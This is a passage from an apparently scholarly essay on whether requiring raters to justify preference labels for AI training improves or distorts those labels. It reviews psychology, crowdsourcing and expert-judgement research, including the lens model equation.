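| Apartments with three attributes | 90 (the same people) | 4.54 | 4.91 |

A third group in the jellybean experiment received no instruction on how to judge and scored 3.44, about the same as the first-impression group. This suggests that deliberation reduced consistency, not that relying on first impressions raised it. In the painting experiment, half of the works came from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and half from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston, and thinking hard didn't help people tell them apart.

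Deliberation made no difference for the simple apartments. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis take this as evidence that deliberation makes ratings less consistent when people must weigh many things at once, because the weights shift from one occasion to the next. In a fifth experiment, everyone deliberated about Chinese characters, but the criteria varied. Ratings shifted by 5.61 points among people who judged only by symmetry, 6.83 among those with no set criteria, and 7.25 among those who worked through five criteria. Using a single criterion evidently makes ratings more consistent, though not necessarily better.

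If the result carried over to comparing texts, developers who required reasons would get noisier labels on answers that differ in many ways. But the evidence is weak. The main comparisons in the five experiments have p-values between 0.028 and 0.05, at or just inside the usual threshold for significance. Five real effects measured with large enough samples would normally produce some much smaller values. Participants also deliberated only briefly. In the first session, people who thought hard spent 4.6 seconds on each Chinese character, compared with 2.4 seconds for the others.

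### How far to trust these results

Web and PubMed searches found no direct replication of the jam study, although it is more than thirty years old and widely retold. The closest is *Thinking too much or too little* (Tordesillas and Chaiken, 1999), which used the choice of college courses again, with some changes to the procedure, to re-examine how the effect arises. In a later poster experiment by Dijksterhuis and van Olden, people who chose at once were no more satisfied with their poster afterwards than people who had deliberated, according to Brain Blogger's *When To Think Less About Your Choices* (2014). This fits poorly with the 1993 result.

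The small number of jams is a bigger weakness of the jam study than its small samples. If students had ranked the five jams at random, their individual correlations with the experts would have had a standard deviation of 0.5, and the averages of two groups of about 24 would typically have differed by around 0.14. The actual gap was 0.44. But everyone tasted the same five jams, so the result depends on what was easy to say about them. If the best jam had been the only one without lumps, writing reasons might have brought the students closer to the experts.

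Newell and Shanks raise further doubts about the jam study in The MIT Press Reader. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they had to rely on memory. Five students in an early version gave their reasons after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. A rater can reread both answers while writing their reasons, so any part of the effect due to fading memory should shrink or disappear.

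The students may also have matched their ratings to their reasons in order to look consistent. Wilson's group tried to prevent this by discarding the written reasons and, in the poster study, letting people choose unobserved. Developers instead store the rationale next to the label, and a reviewer may reject the work if the two disagree, so paid raters probably feel more pressure to be consistent than the students did.

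Newell and Shanks add that very few studies show that giving reasons makes choices objectively worse, rather than just less like someone else's. A shopper only has to please one person, so a choice that differs from the experts' need not be worse. But a developer uses a rater's label to predict what other people will value, so lower agreement with good judges is a loss if those judges want what users want. The experts who ranked the jams may not meet that condition. The course evaluations come closer, because they came from people who had taken the courses.

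Later studies have given little support to a related, more ambitious theory. Dijksterhuis and colleagues argued in 2006 that people choose best between complicated options when they are distracted and weigh the options unconsciously. In their best-known experiment, participants read about four imaginary cars. Of those who then solved anagrams, 60% picked the best car, compared with 25% of those who deliberated, the rate expected from chance. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), report that many other teams found no advantage from distraction. An analysis of 17 data sets found little evidence of an advantage, and the smallest studies showed the largest effects. A later experiment with almost 400 people varied the kind of distraction, the time allowed and the complexity of the choice, and about 60% chose the best option regardless of these changes.

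This failure doesn't refute Wilson's claim that analysing reasons can spoil a choice, because that claim doesn't require a clever unconscious. It does weaken the evidence from the consistency experiments somewhat, since they share an author and a theory with the car study. It also suggests a more ordinary explanation for some of the harm, which is that people were made to think for too long. Payne and colleagues found that deliberation hurt when the experimenter fixed the thinking time, but that people who stopped when they liked did as well as the distracted group. A compulsory text box with a minimum length may likewise keep raters thinking after they have run out of useful thoughts.

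### Reasons that are not the real ones

Other researchers have studied whether people's explanations of their choices are true. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cite causes that had no effect on them and miss causes that did, and that they explain their own behaviour no better than an onlooker could. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. They explained their choice by talking about quality, and didn't think position had mattered even when asked about it directly.

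Newell and Shanks, following a critique from 1978, think the shoppers may have reported their thinking correctly. People looked at the stockings from left to right. If they compared each pair with the one before and switched whenever the new pair seemed no worse, they would end up with the last pair while thinking only about quality. On this account, position determined the order of the comparisons but was not a reason for the choice. Newell and Shanks also cite later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could.

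According to Wikipedia's *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the original claims of the 1977 paper went too far. Hixon and Swann (1993) judged that critics had qualified the case against introspection but not dismissed it. In a reply to Newell and Shanks's review, Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that poor measures of awareness weaken much of the evidence, but say the review understates the evidence for unconscious influence.

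Whether Newell and Shanks are right about the mind matters less for training data than it might seem, because a rater can give a sincere and accurate reason for a biased label. Suppose a rater prefers the longer of two answers because it seems more thorough, when it only repeats itself. "More thorough" may accurately describe what the rater was thinking, but the label is still wrong, just as the shoppers were wrong about the stockings, none of which was better than the others.

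In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had just turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, and their explanations were about as confident and detailed as those for their real choices. One man explained his choice by saying he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wore none. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

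Reviewers can check whether a rater's reason is true of an answer, but not whether it influenced the rater's choice. In the stocking experiment, a reviewer with all four pairs in hand could have rejected quality as a reason, because the pairs did not differ in quality. In the photograph experiment, the man cited earrings that were visible in the photograph he was holding. A reviewer comparing his reason with the picture would have approved it, and with it a label that was the reverse of his choice.

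A rater's stated reason can be useful even when it does not explain their choice. A rater who chose the longer of two answers because of its length may look for a better reason to write down and notice that the shorter answer has a wrong date. The date did not cause the choice, but the error is real, and a developer can use the criticism to fix the answer. The stated reason does harm when the developer treats it as proof that the choice was sound.

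### Finding out what people can say

People may also have a reason but fail to give it because the question was bad. In a well-known gambling experiment, players draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. When researchers asked open questions about what the players knew and felt, the average player seemed to have no idea which decks were good until about the 50th card. When another team asked players to rate each deck and to say which one they would keep if they could have only one, about 85% named a good deck by the 20th card. Newell and Shanks conclude that a fair test of awareness has to be reliable, relevant, prompt and sensitive. A blank box labelled "Why?" at the end of an annotation task falls well short of this, so it will make raters' preferences look more tacit than they are.

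Asking more specific questions doesn't always disturb people's judgement, either. In one experiment that Newell and Shanks describe, people learned to predict an outcome from several clues and rated, at every step, how much they had relied on each clue. Their ratings tracked the clues they actually used, and giving the ratings didn't affect their accuracy. This result is more encouraging than the one with the college courses, perhaps because these participants learned after each prediction whether it was right, whereas raters comparing answers rarely get that feedback.

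There is also evidence that people's choices reveal more about their preferences than their explanations do. In two studies, Reilly and Doherty had participants judge a long series of cases, then calculated statistically how much weight each person had given to each feature. Participants could recognize their own set of weights among other people's far better than earlier research had suggested. But the calculated weights almost always predicted new judgements better than the weights people stated. Part of this gap may come from the method, because people state their weights once, at the end, while the calculation draws on every judgement they made.

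### Asking before or after the choice

The two worries call for different precautions. In the jam and poster studies, people wrote their reasons before they rated anything. If a rater has to explain before choosing, the explanation can change the choice, and the label may favour whichever answer is easier to defend. Recording the label first, and not letting the rater revise it, prevents this for that pair. The reason can still be false, as in the photograph experiment, where participants also chose first and explained afterwards.

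Asking for reasons after the rater has chosen may still affect the choice, because raters who know they must defend every choice in writing can start looking for a defence while they read. None of the experiments tested this directly. A developer could do so by having some raters explain every pair and others explain only a random tenth, requested after they submit the label. The second group would not know in advance which pairs they had to explain, so they would have less reason to choose the answer that is easier to defend. If the two groups' labels differed, the developer would know that requiring an explanation for every pair was changing the data.

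## Experiments in which annotators must justify their labels

Writing reasons made people's judgements worse in the jam and poster studies, but crowdsourcing researchers have often found that annotators label more accurately when they have to support each label with evidence. Both lines of research concern what people can articulate when they choose, but the annotation experiments ask for evidence rather than reasons for a preference, and nearly always concern questions with a right answer.

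### Quoting the evidence

For *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. For example, a worker might be told that someone wants to adopt a dog, then rate a page on a four-point scale from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant". In one version of the task, workers only rated the page, while in another they also pasted in two or three sentences from it to support their rating. The researchers collected five judgements of each of 700 pages in each version and compared them with professional assessors' ratings. They did not use the pasted sentences in this comparison, so any improvement came from the request to provide them.

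| | Rating only | Rating with excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker (relevant or not) | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement among workers (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

In the formal model, a label that is 80% likely to be right is worth 0.36 of a perfect one, and a label that is 65% likely to be right is worth 0.09. Asking for an excerpt therefore made each label about four times as valuable and took about 7% more time. But the gap in accuracy shrank from 15 points with one worker to 6 when the labels of five were averaged. This suggests that the request mostly prevented careless errors, which averaging over more workers also removes. Carelessness was common, since the workers who only gave ratings were right 65% of the time, not far above the 54% they would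 have scored by calling every page relevant without looking.

*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, gives some reasons for caution. The times in the table come from workers who completed at least 20 tasks, who were 8% of the workforce but did about half the work. Even they were slower at first when they had to find an excerpt. In an earlier study by Zaidan and colleagues, highlighting the telling words in film reviews doubled annotation time.

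Pay is a bigger problem because both versions paid five cents a page. Workers who found giving excerpts tedious could leave or avoid that version, so those who stayed may have been more patient. Kutlu and colleagues could partly check for such differences using the 43% of the data that was not later lost. Experienced workers had done a similar share of the work in both versions, and both experienced and inexperienced workers were more accurate when they had to give excerpts. Experience is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but patience might.

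The evidence that free-form reasons improve labels is weaker than the evidence for excerpts. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Drapeau and colleagues in which workers justified their answers, then reconsidered them after reading an opposing argument. Accuracy generally rose, but spending the same money on extra labels raised it more. In a 2017 study by Chang and colleagues, asking for written justifications did not by itself make image labels more accurate. Excerpts may work better because they are harder to fake, since software can confirm that a sentence appears on the page, while a vague remark can pass for a reason. Most rationales for preferring one chatbot answer to another are free-form, so they resemble the justifications in these two studies more than they resemble excerpts.

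A quoted passage can show that a page is relevant, but it can't show that a page is irrelevant, because the rest of the page might still be relevant. Workers who rejected a page sometimes pasted in a sentence that summed it up, and some just wrote "N/A". A rater who finds an answer cold has the same difficulty, because no single passage shows that the whole answer lacks warmth.

The researchers also tried to define each level of relevance in detail, but gave up because every new batch of pages produced borderline cases that the definitions didn't settle, and because the long instructions frustrated workers. They point out that Google's detailed guidelines for judging pages use the phrase "use your judgment" 22 times. Workers could still support individual ratings with evidence, even though nobody had managed to write down the full standard. Their ability to justify individual labels is therefore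 weak evidence that a rubric could replace those labels.

### What a second person can do with a reason

A third version of the task tested whether reasons help other people catch mistakes. One worker rated the page and quoted from it. Four others then saw the rating and quotation and either confirmed or changed the rating. The first worker was right 78% of the time, and the combined result was right 96% of the time. The reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced none. With a single reviewer, accuracy was 85%.

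In one case a worker marked a page "Definitely Not Relevant" for the person who wanted to adopt a dog, but quoted a passage saying that the dogs listed there needed new homes. The reviewer concluded that the worker had clicked the wrong button. Without the quotation, the reviewer would have known only that the two disagreed.

Reasons can also help separate mistakes from differences of opinion, which labels alone cannot do. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 more ratings with excerpts. Two of the researchers examined 200 pages on which the majority of workers disagreed with the professional assessors. They sided with the professionals on 51.5% of the pages and thought the professionals had made an error on 21.5%. They attributed the disagreement on another 20% to subjective considerations, such as how much useful material makes a page relevant.

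Using reasons to filter labels automatically has worked less reliably. In the first experiment, the researchers discarded labels whose excerpts overlapped little with anyone else's, and the combined accuracy rose from 92% to 96%. In the larger one, a similar filter lowered accuracy from 80% to 78%, or to 75% with another way of combining the labels. (The larger experiment had no group that gave ratings alone, so it can't confirm that excerpts improve accuracy.)

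Discarding unusual reasons also assumes that people who are right give the same reason. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) asked people in six groups defined by age and ethnicity to label sentences and questions and mark the words that supported their choice. They found systematic disagreement between the groups. A filter based on overlap could therefore discard sound labels from people who notice different things.

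### Arguing over disputed answers

Workers who only read a reason can't reply to it, so Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, let workers discuss their answers. Their system put two workers who had answered a question differently in a chat, where either could change their answer. The main task was to decide whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place. The official rules are tricky. For example, a national official counts as living in the country, but a city official doesn't count as living in the city.

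On 23 difficult questions, workers who discussed their disagreements improved by an average of 16.7 percentage points, while workers who only read a prewritten argument for the opposing answer improved by 6.8 points. The samples were small (38 people discussed and 12 only read), but the difference was statistically significant. Each discussion took an average of 225 seconds of workers' time, compared with 14 seconds to read an argument and reconsider.

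This cost may be worthwhile where most people make the same mistake. According to Chen and colleagues, majority voting on similar questions levels off at about 65% accuracy, however many people vote. Like the bias in the formal model, a shared misreading of the rules doesn't average out with more labels, but one worker who knows the rule can correct the others. For ordinary training data, though, Chen and colleagues think it may be cheaper to collect more noisy labels, and they recommend keeping discussion for the hardest tasks, such as building difficult test sets or making high-stakes decisions. Their advice works better when errors are random than when annotators share them.

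A second experiment used a word game that looks closer to a matter of taste. In one example, the player must choose whichever of "business", "card" and "knot" goes with "suit" or "tie" but not with "corporation" or "speed". All three fit "suit" or "tie", but "business" is too close to "corporation" and a knot is also a unit of speed, so "card" is the best answer. Twelve workers discussed harder puzzles of this kind, and their average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, though the experiment had no comparison group.

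Players in this game rely on a feel for words to make their first guess, but they can settle a dispute by pointing out a meaning that someone missed. Chen and colleagues also used only puzzles for which expert testers agreed that one answer was best. Two people arguing over the goldfish poems might agree just as often, but without an answer key, no one could check whether they had chosen the better poem or whether the more skilled arguer had simply persuaded the other.

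### When reading a reason misleads

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested how easily written arguments sway people, even on common-sense questions. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was the bedroom. People read an argument for a single answer, an argument against it, or both, then rated the answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

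GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against every answer, right or wrong. Its argument against the bedroom was that people in many households share one. An argument like this draws attention to a possibility without adding facts about the person in the question. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with 1,000 from an earlier study in which people saw no arguments. The table shows average ratings for two sets of 50 questions, one about social situations and one about general knowledge.

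| Argument shown | Social: right answer | Social: wrong answer | Gap | General: right answer | General: wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

People distinguished right answers from wrong ones best when they read no argument. Even a balanced pair of arguments narrowed the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers. An argument for a right answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that people don't expect anyone to argue for the obvious, so an argument that an answer is "plausible" makes it seem merely plausible.

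The ratings without arguments came from different people in an earlier study, which may account for some of the change. This difference can't easily explain why wrong answers scored about a point higher with an argument in their favour than with one against them, since all of those ratings came from the new study. Arguments also shifted the ratings given by 17 language models, so a judge model that reads raters' reasons can be influenced in the same way.

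These results seem to conflict with those from the search task, where reviewers corrected errors without introducing any, but the reasons came from different sources. On the search task, each quotation came from the page itself, and the worker who chose it had usually judged the page correctly. GPT-4o produced equally fluent arguments for right and wrong answers. A rater who reads a model's explanation of why one answer is better is closer to the GPT-4o case, particularly when the model, if asked, would have defended the other answer just as well.

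Recording raters' labels before they see anyone else's reasons also prevents those reasons from influencing the labels. Chen and colleagues followed this order in their experiments with workers in a chat, which let them measure improvement. If raters see the reasons first, five of them may agree because four accepted the fifth's persuasive explanation.

### Explanations of personal preferences

The studies so far concern facts, rules or common sense, but Community Alignment, a dataset from researchers at Meta, contains explanations of personal preferences. For this dataset, 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons, choosing the best of four answers at each turn of a conversation (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). They were told to rely only on their own opinions and to ignore what the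 company or other people might value.

Annotators explained their preferences in roughly 100,000 comparisons, 44% of the total. One preferred an answer "for its measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace". These explanations are more specific than the feedback in PRISM, an earlier dataset in which people generally commented once, after the whole conversation. Annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. They completed training and attention tests, and human auditors checked their explanations.

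Whether someone writes an explanation depends on whether they can articulate their preference, whether the task calls for an explanation, and how much effort they are willing to make. The 44% figure therefore does not measure the share of preferences that people can articulate. As with the swapped photographs, an explanation can also pass an audit without being the real reason for the choice.

The dataset could still help show whether explained preferences differ from unexplained ones. At least ten people judged the same set of answers for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers could check whether a person's choice matches the others' more often when it comes with an explanation. A fair comparison would use explained and unexplained choices on the same prompts and account for who wrote the explanations. Higher agreement among explained choices could still reflect a shared bias, but equal agreement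 would be evidence against using explanations to filter out noise.

### Checkable answers and matters of taste

Justification may help when an answer can be checked and distort judgement when the question is one of taste, which would reconcile the annotation experiments with the jam and poster studies. The findings on search relevance and the residence rules fit the claim about checkable answers, and the poster findings fit the claim about taste.

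Whether a question has a right answer can't fully explain when justifications help, though. A lineup contains one robber, yet witnesses who had described the robber in writing identified him less often. Image labels usually have right answers too, and asking for written justifications did not improve them. It may matter more whether people can point to what decided their answer. Workers can do this by quoting a sentence from a web page, but a witness can't quote a face from memory. Asking for justifications would then be safer for some matters of taste, because a rater who dislikes a cliché can highlight it.

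The experiments also differ in other ways that could explain the results. Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour by clicking quickly, but having to find a passage makes them read the page. Students tasting jam in a laboratory were probably paying attention already and so had less to gain from giving reasons. Workers also had to find support for a rating in the page, while students had to explain their own feelings, which invites guesses about what caused them.

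None of these annotation studies compares justified with unjustified labels on a matter of taste. Search relevance comes closest, since even professional assessors often disagree about it, but the assessors' instructions define relevance in a simplified way that leaves out much of what is personal. Kutlu and colleagues leave more subjective tasks to future work. Community Alignment covers personal preferences but has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how the same people would have chosen without writing explanations.

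A direct test would use preference pairs in which one answer contains a factual error and pairs in which the answers differ only in style. Researchers would randomly assign raters to give only a label, to quote the words that decided their choice, or to explain their choice freely. They could score labels on the factual pairs against the known error. For the style pairs, they could borrow the poster study's method and ask the same raters to choose again a few weeks later, without giving reasons. If the proposed explanation is right, quoting should improve accuracy on the factual pairs, and free explanation should make raters more likely to change their choices on the style pairs.

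## When experts' unexplained judgements deserve trust

Most of the students and crowd workers in these experiments had no special skill in what they were judging. The case for keeping unexplained labels is stronger for experts, because some are reliably right even though they can't explain how they do it. Other experts are just as confident but no more accurate than a novice. A developer who hires doctors, lawyers or novelists as raters needs a way to tell which of their judgements to trust.

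### A regular environment and practice with feedback

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein compared their views on intuitive judgement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent a career documenting its errors, while Klein had studied professionals whose intuitions work, but they agreed on most of the important points.

An early study by Klein and two colleagues, in 1986, found that commanders of firefighting companies usually thought of only one plan. The researchers had expected commanders under time pressure to compare just two. The commanders recognised a familiar pattern in the fire, thought of a plan and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan, and they considered another only if they couldn't easily fix the first. They had learned from more than a decade of real and imagined fires how flames spread through a building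 and what a house looks like before it collapses.

Kahneman and Klein explain such intuitions as recognition, following the psychologist Herbert Simon. Something in the situation acts as a cue, the cue brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. The person need not know what the cue was, just as a child can recognize a dog without being able to say how. But recognition can be skilled only under two conditions:

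- The environment is regular enough to contain cues that predict the outcome.
- The person has had a chance to learn those cues, through long practice and through feedback that is quick and clear.

Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. A building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and the commander soon finds out what happened. Picking shares fails the first condition, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Long-range political forecasting fails it too. A fifteen-year study by Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

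The evidence that the commanders were right is weaker than the evidence about how they thought. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and their record of good outcomes, and seldom have a numerical measure of accuracy.

Practice alone doesn't make judgement reliable, and it can make it worse. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so spread the infection that made the hunches come true. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn, yet they gave too much weight to players' looks. In neither case could anyone have detected the error from the person's confidence. Confidence depends largely on how well the available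 information fits together, so people can be very sure of a judgement based on weak, repetitive evidence. A developer therefore can't make up for a missing explanation by asking how certain the rater feels.

### Whether raters meet the conditions

Raters get a lot of practice but little feedback. They label one pair after another, usually without learning whether the medical advice was correct or the user found the answer helpful. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, observe that people rarely learn how accurate their real-life judgements were, so they excluded from their analysis any study that gave participants feedback.

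When raters do get feedback, it may measure their agreement with other raters, which can teach the wrong lesson. Suppose most raters favour long answers and the developer marks down anyone who often disagrees with the majority. A careful newcomer will learn to favour long answers too, and will take the rising agreement score as a sign of growing skill. The newcomer is in much the same position as the physician with the typhoid patients.

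Raters also bring skills that they learned elsewhere. Kahneman and Klein point out that anyone can hear tension or fatigue in a familiar voice on the phone. People have also spent their lives seeing how others react to remarks, often within a second, so many raters have probably met both conditions for judging whether a reply is condescending. Few have met them for judging whether a legal argument would succeed in court. An unexplained label about tone may therefore deserve more trust than one about law, although a filter on explanations would treat them alike.

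Even a real expert may be skilled at only part of the job, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. In a 1992 review of many professions, James Shanteau found that livestock judges, test pilots and accountants performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but bad at judging signs of fraud. A doctor hired as a rater may spot a dangerous dose at a glance but have little idea whether a frightened patient would understand the answer. The developer should therefore decide how far to trust the doctor on each kind of judgement separately.

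### How outsiders explained the sexing of chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks within a day of hatching, about a month before features such as the rooster's comb appear. Professional sexers sort around 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for about half a second. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), they say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

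Chick sexers meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Male and female chicks differ anatomically, and trainees sort live birds while experts check the results. When working sexers disagree about a chick, they cut it open and look. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each error, so a sexer who was less than about 97% accurate would have lost money.

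Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what chick sexers see. Biederman had puzzled on and off for almost twenty years over a set of 18 pictures of chick genitals without working out how the sexes differ. The researchers took the pictures to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered. He circled a bump the size of a pinhead. When the researchers compared the circled bumps, they saw that the males' bulged outward and the females' were flat or hollow. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

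They then wrote a page of instructions that took about a minute to read, and tested it on people who knew nothing about chicks. Guessing would score 50%.

| | All 18 pictures counted equally | Common types counted more |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before the instructions | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after the instructions | 84% | 89.8% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | 84.1% |

A comparison group that took the test twice without instructions did slightly worse the second time. The instructed novices also struggled with the same pictures as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

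The novices did not become better sexers than the professionals. The pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types, and a sexer can gently squeeze a live bird to check things that a picture doesn't show. The instructions also didn't teach the novices how to expose the bump, which is hard to do by hand. The professionals recalled needing only about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, but two to six years to reach their best, with much of that time spent learning rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that the simple contrast in shape isn't visible in some of these types, and that sexers recognize them by their resemblance to earlier examples. A short rule therefore covered most of the visual skill, but the last few points of accuracy probably depended on remembering many examples.

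Sexers could also put their skill into words a little better than its reputation suggests. Some already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but they had not stated where to look or what to compare. Two outsiders worked this out by studying many cases with an expert who could point to the relevant features, so the skill could be articulated in hindsight.

A developer could try the same with text by having skilled raters mark the words that swayed them in many pairs of answers, then having an analyst look for what the marked passages share. This only works if the developer has kept the labels that raters couldn't explain. It may also work less well for text than for chick sexing, because there is no test like dissection to confirm whether an answer was condescending.

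### An equation for the part that a simple model leaves out

Researchers have a way to measure how much of a person's judgement a short list of cues can account for, and whether the rest is worth anything. The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgement to looking at the world through a lens made of cues. In 1964 Ledyard Tucker gave the idea its usual mathematical form, the lens model equation:

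$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Suppose that a rater predicts how useful people will find each of several hundred answers, and that the developer later learns how useful they were. An analyst lists some cues, such as the number of factual errors, the length and the number of sources. The analyst then fits two linear formulas, which multiply each cue by a weight and add up the results. One formula predicts the real usefulness of an answer from the cues, and the other predicts the rater's score from the same cues. Every term in the equation is a correlation, or comes from one:

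- $r$ is the rater's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the rater's scores and the real outcome.
- $R_e$ is the predictability of the environment, meaning how closely the outcome formula matches the real outcome. It is low if usefulness depends mostly on luck or on things that aren't on the list.
- $R_s$ is the rater's consistency, meaning how closely the rater's formula matches the rater's actual scores. It is low if the rater applies the cues differently from one answer to the next, or relies on something that isn't on the list.
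- $G$ is the match between the two formulas' predictions. A rater who gives length too much weight has a lower $G$.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if answers that the rater scores higher than the rater's formula would also tend to turn out better than the outcome formula predicts.

The two square roots measure how much each formula leaves unexplained. If the cues explain almost everything about either the outcome or the rater's judgements, even a high $C$ adds little to accuracy.

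$C$ is the term that matters most for tacit preferences. A value well above zero means the rater is using information about the outcome that the analyst hasn't listed, while zero means that whatever the rater adds to the listed cues is noise with respect to the outcome. The rest of the equation can also involve tacit knowledge, because a rater may weigh the listed cues sensibly without being able to state the weights.

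Now suppose that the developer replaces the rater with the rater's own formula. The formula has the same weights but applies them in exactly the same way every time, so its accuracy is $G R_e$. It loses everything that $C$ measures. With $R_e = R_s = 0.8$, $G = 0.9$ and $C = 0.1$, the rater's accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.576 + 0.036 = 0.612$$

The formula's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An imitation of the rater is therefore more accurate than the rater, even though the rater knows something that the imitation lacks. The rater's extra knowledge adds 0.036, but inconsistency costs 0.144. In general, the rater wins only if

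$$C > \frac{G\,R_e}{\sqrt{1-R_e^2}}\sqrt{\frac{1-R_s}{1+R_s}}$$

In the example, $C$ would have to exceed 0.4. If the rater's consistency rose to 0.95, a $C$ of about 0.19 would be enough.

### Models that are more accurate than the judges they imitate

Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg of 29 clinicians who judged whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from personality test profiles with scores on 11 scales. The 861 patients already had independent diagnoses. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, and on new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein see only one plausible explanation, that the clinicians' judgements were noisy enough to seriously reduce their accuracy.

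However, the gain can be small or absent. Kaufmann and Wittmann list a study by Hillel Einhorn in which 29 clinicians judged the same kind of profile. The models' correlation with the diagnosis was 0.02 higher than the clinicians' on one set of profiles and 0.05 lower on another.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined five decades of such research, covering 259 sets of conditions and almost 320,000 judgements. (The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249 sets.) People's average accuracy was 0.55, and the average accuracy of their own models was 0.64. The average $C$ was only 0.05. But the results for experts and novices differ a great deal:

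| Average | Experts (27 tasks) | Novices (200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, $r$ | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Predictability, $R_e$ | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Consistency, $R_s$ | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Match, $G$ | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Unlisted knowledge, $C$ | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy of the judge's own model | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Average lead of the model over the judge | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Experts and novices did different tasks, and the cues were less predictive in the experts' tasks, so the experts' lower accuracy doesn't mean that expertise is useless. After adjusting for such differences, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but not more accurate.

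For unexplained preferences, the last two rows of the table and the row for $C$ matter more. Putting each group's averages into the inequality gives a rough estimate of the $C$ a judge would need to match the model. Novices would need about 0.39 but averaged 0.03, while experts would need about 0.23 and averaged 0.17. Replacing novices with a formula therefore loses almost nothing. Experts have knowledge outside the formula that nearly makes up for their inconsistency, so replacing them gains little and discards that knowledge.

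Kaufmann and Wittmann later reached the same conclusion. The model was ahead in 42 of the 52 tasks they analysed. Its average lead was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, with an uncertainty range of −0.07 to 0.10 for the expert figure. When they corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar problems, the overall lead rose from 0.07 to 0.23, so the uncorrected figures may understate what a consistent model can do.

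None of this justifies discarding unexplained labels. Goldberg's formulas were fitted to judgements given without reasons, and they still outperformed the people who made those judgements. A reward model is similarly fitted to raters' choices, and it removes much of their inconsistency by applying one scoring rule to every answer. It can also learn from the whole text, whereas Goldberg's formulas used only 11 numbers, so it may pick up part of what $C$ measures. A rubric with fixed weights is closer to Goldberg's formulas.

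But a model of a judge also reproduces the judge's bias. Goldberg applied his formulas to new cases of the same kind as the old ones, whereas reinforcement learning pushes a language model toward answers that raters have never seen.

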